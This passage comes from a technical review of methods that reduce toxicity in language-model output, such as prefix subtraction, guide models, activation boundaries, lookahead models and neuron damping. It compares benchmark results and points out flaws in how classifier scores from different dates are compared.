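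Subtraction also reduced gender bias, from 0.201 to 0.157 in OPT-6.7B and from 0.252 to 0.146 in GPT-J. It helped more than the negative instruction did, even on GPT-J, where the instruction had helped.

When the prompts were toxic, human raters judged 56.0% of the unmodified model's continuations toxic, compared with 43.8% for PREADD with the static prefix. Fluency and relevance did not differ significantly. In an earlier comparison of 100 pairs, raters preferred PREADD more often on toxicity (43% to 30%), but preferred the unmodified text more often on fluency (41% to 32%) and relevance (42% to 31%). Pei and colleagues then had raters judge each text separately, because a pairwise choice can penalise a text that is only slightly less fluent. That is a fair reason, although they made the change after seeing the pairwise results.

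Considerable toxicity remains. In one randomly chosen example, the prompt calls white people vile, and PREADD's continuation praises Black people before calling white girls "gross". In other cases the text avoids abuse by drifting to another subject. The negative instruction turned the complaint about a jacket into an attack on its buyers, while PREADD turns it into a remark about the jacket's resale price.

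A stronger setting lowers toxicity further but damages the text. On toxic prompts, $\alpha=-2$ gave a toxicity of 0.274 and a perplexity of 83.3, while $\alpha=-5$ gave 0.213 and 198.4. Pei and colleagues report that text tends to degenerate when $\alpha$ is above about 2.5 or below about $-2.5$, mainly when they use the method to strengthen a prefix. They attribute this to nonsensical tokens gaining too much probability.

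The formula shows how that can happen during suppression. Suppose a stray fragment has a probability of 1 in 100,000 after "The driver was", and the toxic prefix reduces it to 1 in 10 million. With $\alpha=-1$ its final probability is still below 0.1%, but with $\alpha=-3$ it is 83%, because the method boosts the fragment for being so much less likely after the toxic prefix. Pei and colleagues recommend removing very unlikely tokens before applying the formula, which avoids this problem. The problem hardly arises in self-debiasing, which never boosts a word for becoming less likely after the prefix.

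### Why subtraction does not depend on "not"

The toxic prefix contains no negation. The model only has to do ordinary prediction, continuing text that has been introduced as rude, and the formula then reverses the prefix's effect. If OPT-6.7B nearly ignores the "not" in "does not contain profane language", the negative instruction fails, but subtraction is unaffected.

Schick and colleagues point out that a disclaimer suggests a sensitive topic. With subtraction, any such suggestion affects only the comparison run, which the model never samples from. A shift in topic can still do harm indirectly, because the prefix also makes harmless words related to the topic more likely, and the method then suppresses them. Schick and colleagues found that their algorithm often filtered out harmless words.

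If this explanation is right, the description should matter a lot. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, tested this with self-debiasing on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and 1,200 challenging prompts. They replaced the toxic descriptions with polite ones (such as "polite, respectful, or reasonable language"), random characters, or blanks. The figures are averages over the same six attributes.

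| Description in the prefix | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No self-debiasing | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Toxic | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Polite | 18.7% | 13.0% |
| Random characters | 20.9% | 15.8% |
| Blank | 22.7% | 19.0% |

The toxic descriptions worked best, but subtracting the effect of polite descriptions also made the text less toxic, when it should have made it more toxic. This is less surprising if polite descriptions make toxic words more likely, as Wang and colleagues' positive prefix did, because subtracting their effect would then make those words less likely.

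That cannot explain the random characters, which achieved about half of the toxic descriptions' reduction at $\lambda=100$. One possible reason is that any prefix slightly disturbs the probabilities, and self-debiasing penalizes every increase. At $\lambda=100$, a rise of 0.02 cuts a word's probability by 86%, and six prefixes give each word's probability six chances to rise at random. The most likely words are the most exposed, since their probabilities can change the most. Models tend to continue the challenging prompts with abuse, so almost any disturbance would lead away from toxic text. At $\lambda=10$, where small random increases matter less, random characters achieved only about a fifth of the reduction. Part of the benefit at high strength therefore probably doesn't come from the model's knowledge of toxicity.

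Morabito and colleagues also tried a direct request, beginning "Be positive, polite, respectful", on the same model and prompts. It raised the average from 22.2% to 27.3%, but lowered it from 11.9% to 7.2% in an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. They could not test self-debiasing on that GPT-3 model because OpenAI did not release its full next-word probabilities.

Their averages are not comparable with Schick and colleagues' because Perspective API changed during the study. The update reduced the average for one unchanged set-up from 28.6% to 16.2%, while the share of toxic texts barely changed.

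### Combining the two methods

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) compared both methods on larger base models in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*. They had each model reply to 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan's politics board and scored the replies with Perspective API.

They also introduced a formula that combines features of both. Like self-debiasing, it changes only the words that the toxic prefix makes more likely, and like PREADD, it uses ratios. They build it with what they call a union operator, but it simplifies to

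$$P_{\text{new}}(w)\propto P(w\mid\text{prompt})\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{P(w\mid\text{prompt})}{P(w\mid\text{prefix, prompt})}\right)^{k/(1-k)}$$

where $k$ is a weight between 0 and 1. In the table, mean toxicity comes first and perplexity according to the unmodified model follows in brackets.

| Method | Llama 2 13B | Pythia 12B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.288 (13.5) | 0.264 (22.9) | 0.269 (19.8) |
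| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.251 (15.5) | 0.230 (27.7) | 0.253 (22.5) |
| PREADD, α = −1.5 | 0.208 (12.7) | 0.183 (32.4) | 0.190 (23.1) |
| Union, k = 0.96 | 0.201 (11.1) | 0.170 (22.9) | 0.193 (19.7) |

PREADD reduced toxicity by about 30% in all three models, so subtraction does not only work on small or old ones. The paper gives PREADD's weight as 0.6, which is equivalent to $\alpha=-1.5$ after rescaling. Self-debiasing came last, but $\lambda=10$ is the mildest setting Schick and colleagues reported, and a higher one might have closed the gap.

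The union formula was about as effective as PREADD or slightly better, and its text had lower perplexity under the unmodified model. When GPT-4 compared replies for toxicity and relevance, it chose the union formula's in 40% to 41% of cases and PREADD's in 32% to 38%. With $k=0.96$, the exponent is 24, so a word loses more than half its probability even if the toxic prefix raises that probability only from 0.30 to 0.31. The formula therefore nearly bans any word that the prefix makes noticeably more likely, which could make it vulnerable to the same accidental changes as self-debiasing at high strength. Adding a small contribution from a toxicity classifier lowered the toxicity scores further, to between 0.148 and 0.174.

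### Classifier-free guidance

A very similar formula came to language models from image generation, where it makes pictures match their captions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to text. Classifier-free guidance compares a model's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$\log P_{\text{new}}(w)=\log P(w)+\gamma\big(\log P(w\mid\text{prompt})-\log P(w)\big)$$

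up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\gamma=1$, this is ordinary prompting, and higher values strengthen the prompt. One can also replace the run without the prompt with a run on a negative prompt, which represents what the text should move away from. The formula then becomes

$$P_{\text{new}}(w)\propto\frac{P(w\mid\text{prompt})^{\gamma}}{P(w\mid\text{negative prompt})^{\gamma-1}}$$

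If the negative prompt is the toxic prefix followed by the ordinary prompt, then $\gamma=2$ gives exactly the same result as PREADD with $\alpha=-1$.

However, Sanchez and colleagues did not test toxicity, and their negative prompt did not describe anything bad. It was the default instruction for GPT4All-J, an instruction-tuned chatbot. The positive prompt was an edited version that asked for a sad response, for example, so subtracting the negative prompt's effect exaggerated the effect of the word "sad". Seventy-one people cast 611 votes. At $\gamma=3$, they thought the guided answer followed the instruction better 75% of the time, and it stayed as relevant to the user's question as before. Relevance declined from $\gamma=4$.

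Strong guidance also made a base model worse at writing programs. CodeGen-350M solved 11.0% of the problems on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at $\gamma=1.1$ and 8.6% at $\gamma=2$. The useful range evidently depends on the task, so the fact that $\gamma=3$ worked for a chatbot's style is no reason to use it against toxicity.

Later work on guidance has mostly concerned chat models. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that guidance helped these models follow a developer's standing instructions, but that no current technique made them follow them reliably. This kind of guidance strengthens the effect of an instruction, so if a base model misreads the instruction, guidance could well strengthen the wrong effect. With a negative instruction on OPT-6.7B, for example, it would probably increase toxicity further.

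### The cost of the extra runs

Every comparison requires another run of the model for each token. PREADD and classifier-free guidance need two runs, while self-debiasing needs one run plus one for each attribute, or seven for the six attributes Schick and colleagues tested. Sanchez and colleagues compared guidance with spending the same computation on a model twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of nine standard tasks, and each option did better on two of the other four. Guidance needs less memory than a larger model.

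Dekoninck and colleagues sped up generation with speculative sampling. The model first writes several tokens using only part of the formula. A single run of the other part then checks them all, keeps those that pass and replaces the first that fails. The text follows the same probabilities as it would without the shortcut. In tests on a Llama 2 chat model with one added prompt, this cut the time per token from about 49 milliseconds to between 30 and 33, compared with 25 for the model alone. The speedup shrinks as the added prompt gets more weight, because more tokens fail the check. Strong suppression of toxicity would therefore probably benefit less.

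The methods also need access to the next-word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and a model that responds to the description. The smallest GPT-2 could not distinguish toxic text from harmless text when prompted to, and in a model that weak, a description may change the probabilities in ways that have little to do with toxicity.

If a prefix has only a weak effect on the model, the model can instead be compared with a copy trained on toxic text, using the same formula. *UniDetox* (2025) uses such a comparison to generate detoxifying text and then trains models on it, so the extra runs are needed only once. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a small toxic model to help a base model rewrite toxic passages, lowering the probabilities of only the tokens that the toxic model favors. Both approaches require toxic training data, whereas describing toxicity in a prefix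 does not.

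## Guide models that reweight each next word

PREADD only works if the base model responds to a toxic prefix. A guide model doesn't depend on this. It runs beside the base model and adjusts its next-word probabilities, but it usually needs training on text that people or a classifier have labelled as toxic or harmless.

### DExperts

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used two guides at once. Both were copies of GPT-2 trained further on online comments from a Jigsaw dataset, in which several people had judged each comment. The researchers trained the toxic guide on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the judges had called toxic, and the harmless guide on about 1.4 million that no judge had called toxic.

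At every step, the base model and both guides read the text so far and compute a logit for each possible next token. With $z$ for the base model's logits, $z^+$ for the harmless guide's and $z^-$ for the toxic guide's, the new probabilities are

$$P_{\text{new}}=\text{softmax}\big(z+\alpha\,(z^+-z^-)\big)$$

In terms of probabilities, this is the same as

$$P_{\text{new}}(w)\propto P(w)\left(\frac{P^+(w)}{P^-(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

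The two guide models in DExperts don't have to write well. Both imitate online comments, so habits all commenters share, such as bad spelling, largely cancel out in the subtraction. What remains is mostly the difference between toxic and harmless comments. PREADD uses a similar ratio but contrasts two prompts instead of two models.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The logits below are invented, and $\alpha$ is 2, the value they used for toxicity.

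| Next word | Base logit | Harmless guide | Toxic guide | New logit | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 55% | 7% |
| "his" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 33% | 82% |
| "a" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 11% |

No list of banned words would contain "her", but here it leads towards an assault, while "his" might lead to a coat.

Liu and colleagues discard every token outside the base model's nucleus before combining the logits. The guides can then only reweight tokens that were already fairly likely under the base model, so the method cannot boost stray fragments as PREADD can at high strength.

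They tested GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with the standard 25 continuations. GPT-2 XL measured the perplexity of the output.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Harmless guide alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
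| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, toxic guide only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The harmless guide is not much less toxic than GPT-2 when it writes on its own, even though it trained only on comments that nobody had called toxic. Most of the reduction in toxicity comes from the contrast between the guides. Guides with about a sixth of the base model's parameters reduced toxicity slightly more than guides of the same size as the base model, but the resulting text was somewhat less fluent.

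The toxic guide also works without the harmless one, with the base model taking the harmless guide's place in the formula. This version still beat GeDi, but its text was less fluent and more repetitive. Using one guide worked much worse in a separate sentiment test, where the task was to continue negative prompts with positive text. Two guides produced positive text 36% of the time, while a negative guide alone, used at a lower strength, did so only 4% of the time. Steering away from one kind of text evidently does not always produce its opposite, although for toxicity steering away may be enough.

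Human raters found a smaller difference than the classifier did. They compared pairs of continuations and judged the DExperts one less toxic 10% more often than the other, with no difference in fluency. The smaller difference is unsurprising because the raters saw continuations drawn at random, most of which were probably harmless under both methods, whereas expected maximum toxicity depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

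Guide models can work with little labelled data. Guides trained on only about 650 comments each reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Training took around three minutes on one graphics processor.

### The shared vocabulary

DExperts adds logits token by token, so the guides must use the same vocabulary as the base model. If token 5,000 is "rude" in one model and "table" in another, the sum is meaningless. The guides can otherwise be quite different from the base model. Liu and colleagues used their GPT-2 guides on GPT-3 Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model OpenAI offered, which has the same vocabulary as GPT-2. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293 and toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1%, even though OpenAI's API returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

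A Llama model has a different vocabulary from GPT-2, so it needs its own guides. This is probably one reason so many published DExperts results are still for GPT-2. The problem is more practical than fundamental, since anyone with a small model from the right family and some labelled comments can train new guides.

Running three models also slows generation. Surana and colleagues found a tenfold slowdown for DExperts, though other published estimates are two or three times the base model's time per token. Small guides should reduce the slowdown, particularly if the base model is large.

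### Related guides

PPLM, which came before DExperts, uses a classifier to shift activations instead of logits. This lets it change how the model processes the text as well as which word it chooses, but it needs repeated passes through the model. GeDi replaces the classifier with a small language model that has learned to write either toxic or harmless text, depending on a code placed in front. It compares the probabilities under the two codes and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the text is to be harmless after each possible next word, covering the whole vocabulary at once. FUDGE, from the same year as DExperts, trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the desired property. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu and colleagues (2022) deliberately made a GPT-2 toxic and used it to re-rank another model's candidate words, much like the version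 of DExperts that has only a toxic guide.

### A boundary inside the base model

A base model that has read a great deal of abuse may already represent toxicity well enough to serve as its own guide. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, built a method called SASA on this idea. They ran about 2 million comments from the Jigsaw dataset through the base model and recorded its final activations at the last token of each one. They then computed the average activations of the harmless comments, $\mu_1$, and of the toxic ones, $\mu_2$, along with a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how activations vary around those averages. If both groups follow bell curves of the same shape, the best boundary between them is flat, and the distance of a text $x$ with activations $g(x)$ from it is

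$$m(x)=\frac{v^{\top}\big(g(x)-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1+\mu_2)\big)}{\lVert v\rVert}\qquad\text{with}\qquad v=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

Positive distances are on the harmless side. No neural network needs training, because the boundary follows directly from the averages and the matrix.

While the model writes, SASA appends each likely next token to the text in turn, measures the resulting distance, and tilts the sampling:

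$$P_{\text{new}}=\text{softmax}\big(z+\beta\,\text{softmax}(m)\big)$$

In the earlier prompt "The driver was", "late" has a probability of 0.60, "tired" 0.30 and "stupid" 0.10. Suppose that "stupid" puts the text at a distance of −1 and the other two words put it at +0.5. The inner softmax gives "stupid" a score of 0.10 and each of the others 0.45. With $\beta=5$, the probability of "stupid" falls from 10% to 1.9%. With more candidates, the inner scores are smaller on average, which is presumably why Ko and colleagues used values of $\beta$ up to 500.

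They tested SASA on GPT-2 Large and the base version of Llama 2 7B. They mainly compared it with RAD, a 2023 method that adjusts the logits in the same way but takes its scores from a separately trained reward model. The table gives expected maximum toxicity for Llama 2 7B, with perplexity, computed with Llama 2 70B, in brackets.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
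| Unmodified | 0.323 (5.14) | 0.870 (5.28) |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.167 (6.08) | 0.550 (6.86) |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.143 (6.41) | 0.481 (7.33) |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.188 (7.01) | 0.624 (6.75) |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.101 (7.59) | 0.426 (7.20) |

SASA reached the lowest toxicity on both sets of prompts. On the challenging prompts, its strongest setting was also slightly more fluent than RAD's. On the non-toxic prompts, RAD had the better trade-off between toxicity and fluency over the range that both methods covered. It reached a toxicity of 0.143 at a perplexity of 6.41, while SASA needed a perplexity of 7.34 to reach 0.146. The same was true of GPT-2 Large, where RAD's toxicity was 0.114 and SASA's was 0.191 at a perplexity of about 10. The base model's own activations can therefore replace a trained guide, but the text can be less fluent at a similar level of toxicity.

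SASA is faster than RAD, however. Generating all the text for one test with Llama 2 7B took 2.9 hours without intervention, 3.1 hours with SASA and 5.6 hours with RAD, although Ko and colleagues had not optimised either method for speed. Combining SASA with a list of 403 banned words lowered expected maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts from 0.426 to 0.178, but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

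In one of the paper's examples, the prompt quotes someone who threatens to destroy a woman and "treat her like". Llama 2 completes the sentence with an insult. With SASA at $\beta=50$, it writes "she deserves" and attributes the quotation to a 23-year-old at an air base. The continuation is no longer abusive by itself, but the full text still contains the threat, which the scores seem to miss.

SASA also reduced toxicity in an instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 0.727 to 0.234 on the challenging prompts, a larger drop than in base Llama 2. Ko and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes toxicity easier to detect from the activations, but the two models also differ in Llama generation and training data.

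### Estimating where the text is heading

SASA judges the text up to the next word. An innocent word can still be the start of an insult, so a better question is how likely the finished text is to be harmless. By Bayes' rule, a model that wrote only harmless text would choose its next word with probability

$$P(w\mid\text{text},\text{harmless})\propto P(w\mid\text{text})\times P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{text},w)$$

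The last factor is an average over every possible continuation. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ different continuations of 20 tokens, too many to compute the average exactly. FUDGE trains a classifier to estimate it. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) instead replaces GPT-2, for this factor only, with a much simpler model for which the average can be computed exactly.

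The simpler model is a hidden Markov model with 4,096 hidden states. The state at each position alone determines the probabilities of the current token and of the next state. Weng and colleagues generated 10 million texts with GPT-2 Large and trained the model on them, which took about 20 hours in total on one graphics processor. They also gave each token $w$ a weight $q(w)$ between 0 and 1, and estimated how harmless a text is by multiplying the weights of its tokens.

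The two simplifications make the average easy to compute by working backwards from the end of the text. Let $V_t(s)$ be the expected product of the weights still to come if the model is in state $s$ at position $t$. At the last position it is 1, and before that

$$V_t(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\Big(\sum_{w}P(w\mid s')\,q(w)\Big)V_{t+1}(s')$$

These values do not depend on the prompt, so the program computes and stores them once. During generation, it only has to update the probabilities of the hidden states after each candidate word and look up the stored values.

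In an invented example, the text is either calm or hostile and stays that way for the five tokens after the next word. The average token weight is 0.99 in the calm state and 0.80 in the hostile one, so the expected product of the five weights is $0.99^5=0.95$ in the calm state and $0.80^5=0.33$ in the hostile one.

| Next word after "The driver was" | Base probability | Own weight | Chance of hostile state | Estimated harmlessness | New probability |
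|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "late" | 0.60 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| "such" | 0.30 | 1.0 | 60% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| "stupid" | 0.10 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.23 | 0.03 |

"Such" is a harmless word with a full weight of 1, but it becomes less likely because an insult often follows it.

The weights measure toxicity only crudely because multiplying them ignores word order. For example, "you are not stupid, he is" and "he is not, you are stupid" get the same score. Weng and colleagues found that the weights reproduced toxicity scores with an error of 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. TRACE still reduced GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.187 and its toxicity probability from 25.4% to 2.6%, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.5. A stronger setting reduced toxicity further, to 0.163 and 1.6%, at a perplexity of 29.8. Generation took about 10% longer than with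 GPT-2 alone.

The researchers compared TRACE with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model itself to prefer harmless text. DPO reached 0.180 and 2.6% on GPT-2 Large, but its continuations were less varied. On Gemma 2B, TRACE lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.359 to 0.189, and DPO lowered it to 0.222.

TRACE also did not seem to reduce toxicity by avoiding politics. A separate classifier gave the text an average political score of 0.169 without TRACE and 0.168 with it. As with the INST labels, Perspective API supplied both the training scores and the test scores, so some of the reduction may be specific to that classifier.

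A weakness of TRACE is that its hidden Markov model makes little use of the prompt. After "they fired the coach after just one", the next word is likely to be "season" or "game", but replacing "coach" with "employee" should change the prediction. The hidden Markov model makes almost the same prediction for both. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrected this with a method called LTLA, developed partly by the same researchers. LTLA uses a single trained layer to estimate the current hidden state from GPT-2's activations, and uses the hidden Markov model only to predict what follows. The stored values remain usable because the prompt affects only the starting state.

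LTLA reduced GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.152 and its toxicity probability from 25.4% to 1.5%. Perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8, and generation took 14% longer. The paper's text describes the drop from 0.254 to 0.015 as "average" toxicity in one place and "maximum" toxicity in another, but the full results table shows that these figures are toxicity probabilities.

The improvement over TRACE's stronger setting is small, from 0.163 to 0.152. The TRACE figures match those in the earlier paper exactly, so they were probably copied from it. LTLA's hidden Markov model was trained on continuations of RealToxicityPrompts prompts, while TRACE's was trained on text that GPT-2 generated without a prompt, which could account for some of the difference.

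Both methods need the lookahead length to be set in advance. In a test on longer texts, LTLA looked 128 tokens ahead while GPT-2 generated continuations of 1,000 tokens. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156 with no loss of fluency, so LTLA does not seem to depend on texts being short.

### A table with rows from different years

LTLA's full table compares it with ten other methods, and at first sight it contains some startling failures:

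| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.385 | 25.4% |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% |
| TRACE, stronger setting | 0.163 | 1.6% |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 1.5% |

The rows come from different experiments, which is why PPLM appears to double the toxicity probability of the model it is supposed to detoxify. Weng and colleagues, whose appendix has a table with the same rows, say that the figures for PPLM, further training, GeDi and DExperts are from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper. In that experiment, unmodified GPT-2 Large scored 0.527 and 52.0%, so PPLM made almost no difference, and further training helped. GPT-2's perplexity is nearly the same in both papers (25.5 and 25.6), so the text itself had probably not changed much, and the lower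 toxicity of the later baseline must come mainly from updates to Perspective API.

The table also makes DExperts look worse than it is. Ko and colleagues give another set of figures for the older methods, taken from the RAD paper. The perplexities match those of Liu and colleagues to two decimal places, but the toxicity scores are much lower, which suggests that someone rescored the original texts with a newer version of the classifier. In this set, DExperts has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.201 and a toxicity probability of 2.1%, which reduces LTLA's lead in toxicity probability from about 11 percentage points to less than one. This comparison is still approximate because the scores come from different dates.

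The fluency figures in Ko and colleagues' table have a similar problem. The table lists a perplexity of 6.6 for GPT-2 Large and 32.4 for DExperts, which would be a roughly fivefold increase. Liu and colleagues measured both models in the same way and found an increase of about a quarter.

A simple correction cannot fix such tables, because the scores did not all fall in proportion when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published output of several methods. Further training on non-toxic text gained more from the update than the other older methods did. They recommend rescoring old outputs whenever a new method is compared with them, and treating results as not comparable if the outputs are unavailable.

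### Changing the prompt's numbers

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, followed that advice and reran all their baselines. Their method, TIDE, changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens when they enter the model. It needs no trained guide and does not alter the next-word probabilities directly.

TIDE first lets the model continue the prompt and has Perspective API score the result. If the score is too high, it makes several copies of the embeddings, adds a little random noise to each, and scores the continuation of every copy. Noise that lowers the score points in a useful direction. With $X$ for the embeddings, $U_i$ for the noise in copy $i$, $\mu$ for its size, $N$ for the number of copies and $\Phi$ for the toxicity score, the estimated direction of rising toxicity is

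$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

TIDE takes a step the opposite way and repeats this for up to ten steps, stopping once the score drops below 0.5. The changes are so small that converting the new embeddings back into tokens always gives the original prompt.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested it on GPT-2 Large, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The results below are for GPT-2 Large on the challenging prompts, with three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1.

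| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 | 62.1% | 4.20 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

DExperts and SASA barely helped. A temperature of 0.1 raises the ratio between two words' probabilities to the tenth power, so a word that is three times as likely as its rival becomes about 59,000 times as likely. A guide then has to reverse the order of the words to have much effect. RAD and GeDi still worked, so low temperature does not make reweighting ineffective in general. The earlier results for DExperts and SASA come from tests with more random sampling and may not apply to programs that run a model at low temperature.

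TIDE's near-zero toxicity probability is less impressive than it looks because the method keeps trying until Perspective API gives a score below 0.5, and the same API is then used to measure the toxicity of the output. In a second test scored with Detoxify, TIDE still produced less toxic text than the other methods at similar perplexity, so the gain is not limited to one classifier. TIDE works "without training" only in the sense that it uses a toxicity classifier that has already been trained.

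TIDE also takes a lot of compute. On GPT-2 Large, it used an average of 3.17 steps with nine continuations each, or nearly 30 continuations for every one it kept. This took up to 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD. A much simpler method would be to sample 30 continuations at a higher temperature and keep the least toxic. None of the six baselines does this, so it is unclear how much the search through embeddings adds.

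### Word counts as a guide

The simplest recent method, SWAI, uses no neural guide. An, Park and colleagues (2026) present it in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*. SWAI counts how often each token occurs in two sets of labelled text, such as toxic and harmless comments. It then scores how strongly the token is associated with the desired kind of text, with a correction that keeps rare tokens from getting extreme scores. At each step, it takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, picks the half with the highest scores, and adds 1.5 to their logits. This multiplies the odds of a favoured token against one that isn't favoured by about 4.5. SWAI resembles TRACE without the look-ahead, since both start from a fixed score for each token.

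An and colleagues used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-4o, acting as judge, recognised the intended reading level in 84.5% of the texts the 8B model produced with the method, compared with 37.1% when a prompt merely asked for that level. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 percentage points, so the benefit comes from the word statistics and not from random changes to the logits.

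The toxicity experiment is much weaker evidence about detoxification. It measured how often the output matched a request for either toxic or harmless text. SWAI matched the request 78.3% of the time, DExperts 76.9% and a plain prompt 50.3%. But the plain prompt scored low because the model hardly ever wrote toxic text when asked to. Its reported precision of 100% means that it wrote no toxic text when asked for harmless text, so SWAI could not improve on it at avoiding toxicity.

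Even the ranking is doubtful, because the published figures imply that half of the requests in the plain prompt's test were for toxic text, compared with only about 35% in SWAI's test. A method that usually writes harmless text will match more requests in SWAI's test, whether or not it gives better control.

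## Damping the neurons that respond to toxic text

SASA uses a base model's activations to detect toxicity but adjusts only the next-word probabilities. AurA, developed mainly at Apple and introduced in *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), reduces the activations themselves. It scores each neuron by how well that neuron distinguishes toxic text from other text, and reduces the output of higher-scoring neurons more. The model needs no further training, and the method has no strength setting to tune.

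### Scoring the neurons

A neuron here means a single output of a linear layer outside the model's attention blocks. MPT-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, has 655,360 such neurons. Suau and colleagues ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset through each model and recorded every neuron's highest value in each comment. The highest value makes more sense than the average if a single insult can make a long comment toxic.

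Any neuron can serve as a crude toxicity detector that flags a comment when the neuron's peak activation exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more non-toxic ones. The ROC curve plots the share of toxic comments flagged against the share of non-toxic comments flagged, over all thresholds. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a random toxic comment has a higher peak than a random non-toxic one. A useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

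Suppose a neuron peaks at 4 and 2 in two toxic comments, and at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 in five harmless ones. Pairing each toxic comment with each harmless one gives ten pairs. The peak of 4 is higher than all five harmless peaks and the peak of 2 is higher than three of them, so the AUROC is 8/10, or 0.8.

AurA multiplies the output of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by

$$\alpha=1-2\,(\text{AUROC}-0.5)$$

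The neuron in the example keeps $1-2\times0.3=0.4$, or 40%, of its output. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 would keep 80%, and a perfect detector would keep nothing. In practice, the most heavily damped neurons kept about 20% to 30%, which corresponds to an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.9. AurA does not damp neurons at or below 0.5. A neuron at 0.2 is as informative as one at 0.8, but it responds to harmless text, so there is no reason to damp it.

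### Why not switch them off?

A simpler method is to set the toxicity neurons to zero. When Suau and colleagues did this to every neuron that scored above 0.5 in MPT-7B, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.98 to over 1,000. Halving their output was just as destructive. A neuron that responds to insults probably responds to many other things too, and later layers depend on its signal.

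A cut-off of 0.5 also includes about half of the neurons unrelated to toxicity, which score slightly above 0.5 by chance. With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, an unrelated neuron's AUROC should fall between about 0.47 and 0.53 in 95% of cases. AurA would then remove no more than about 6% of its output, while zeroing would remove all of it.

Zeroing can reduce toxicity if it is limited to the highest-scoring neurons, but the right number differs between models. In MPT-7B, zeroing reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.1 at best, and toxicity and perplexity both rose once the number of zeroed neurons passed about 2,000. Halving the outputs of a well-chosen number of neurons reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92, while AurA reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.8 and raised perplexity by 0.34. A tuned method can therefore reduce toxicity more than AurA, but it requires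 searching for the best number of neurons and scaling factor for each model.

To check whether damaging the model would by itself lower toxicity, the researchers halved the output of randomly chosen neurons in MPT-7B. Perplexity rose but toxicity hardly changed, so the benefit depends on which neurons are damped. In self-debiasing at high strength, by contrast, random characters reduced toxicity about half as much as real descriptions of toxicity did.

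### A permanent change to the weights

AurA does not have to intervene while the model runs. A linear layer computes each neuron's output from its inputs $x$, a row of weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Scaling the output is the same as scaling the weights and the constant:

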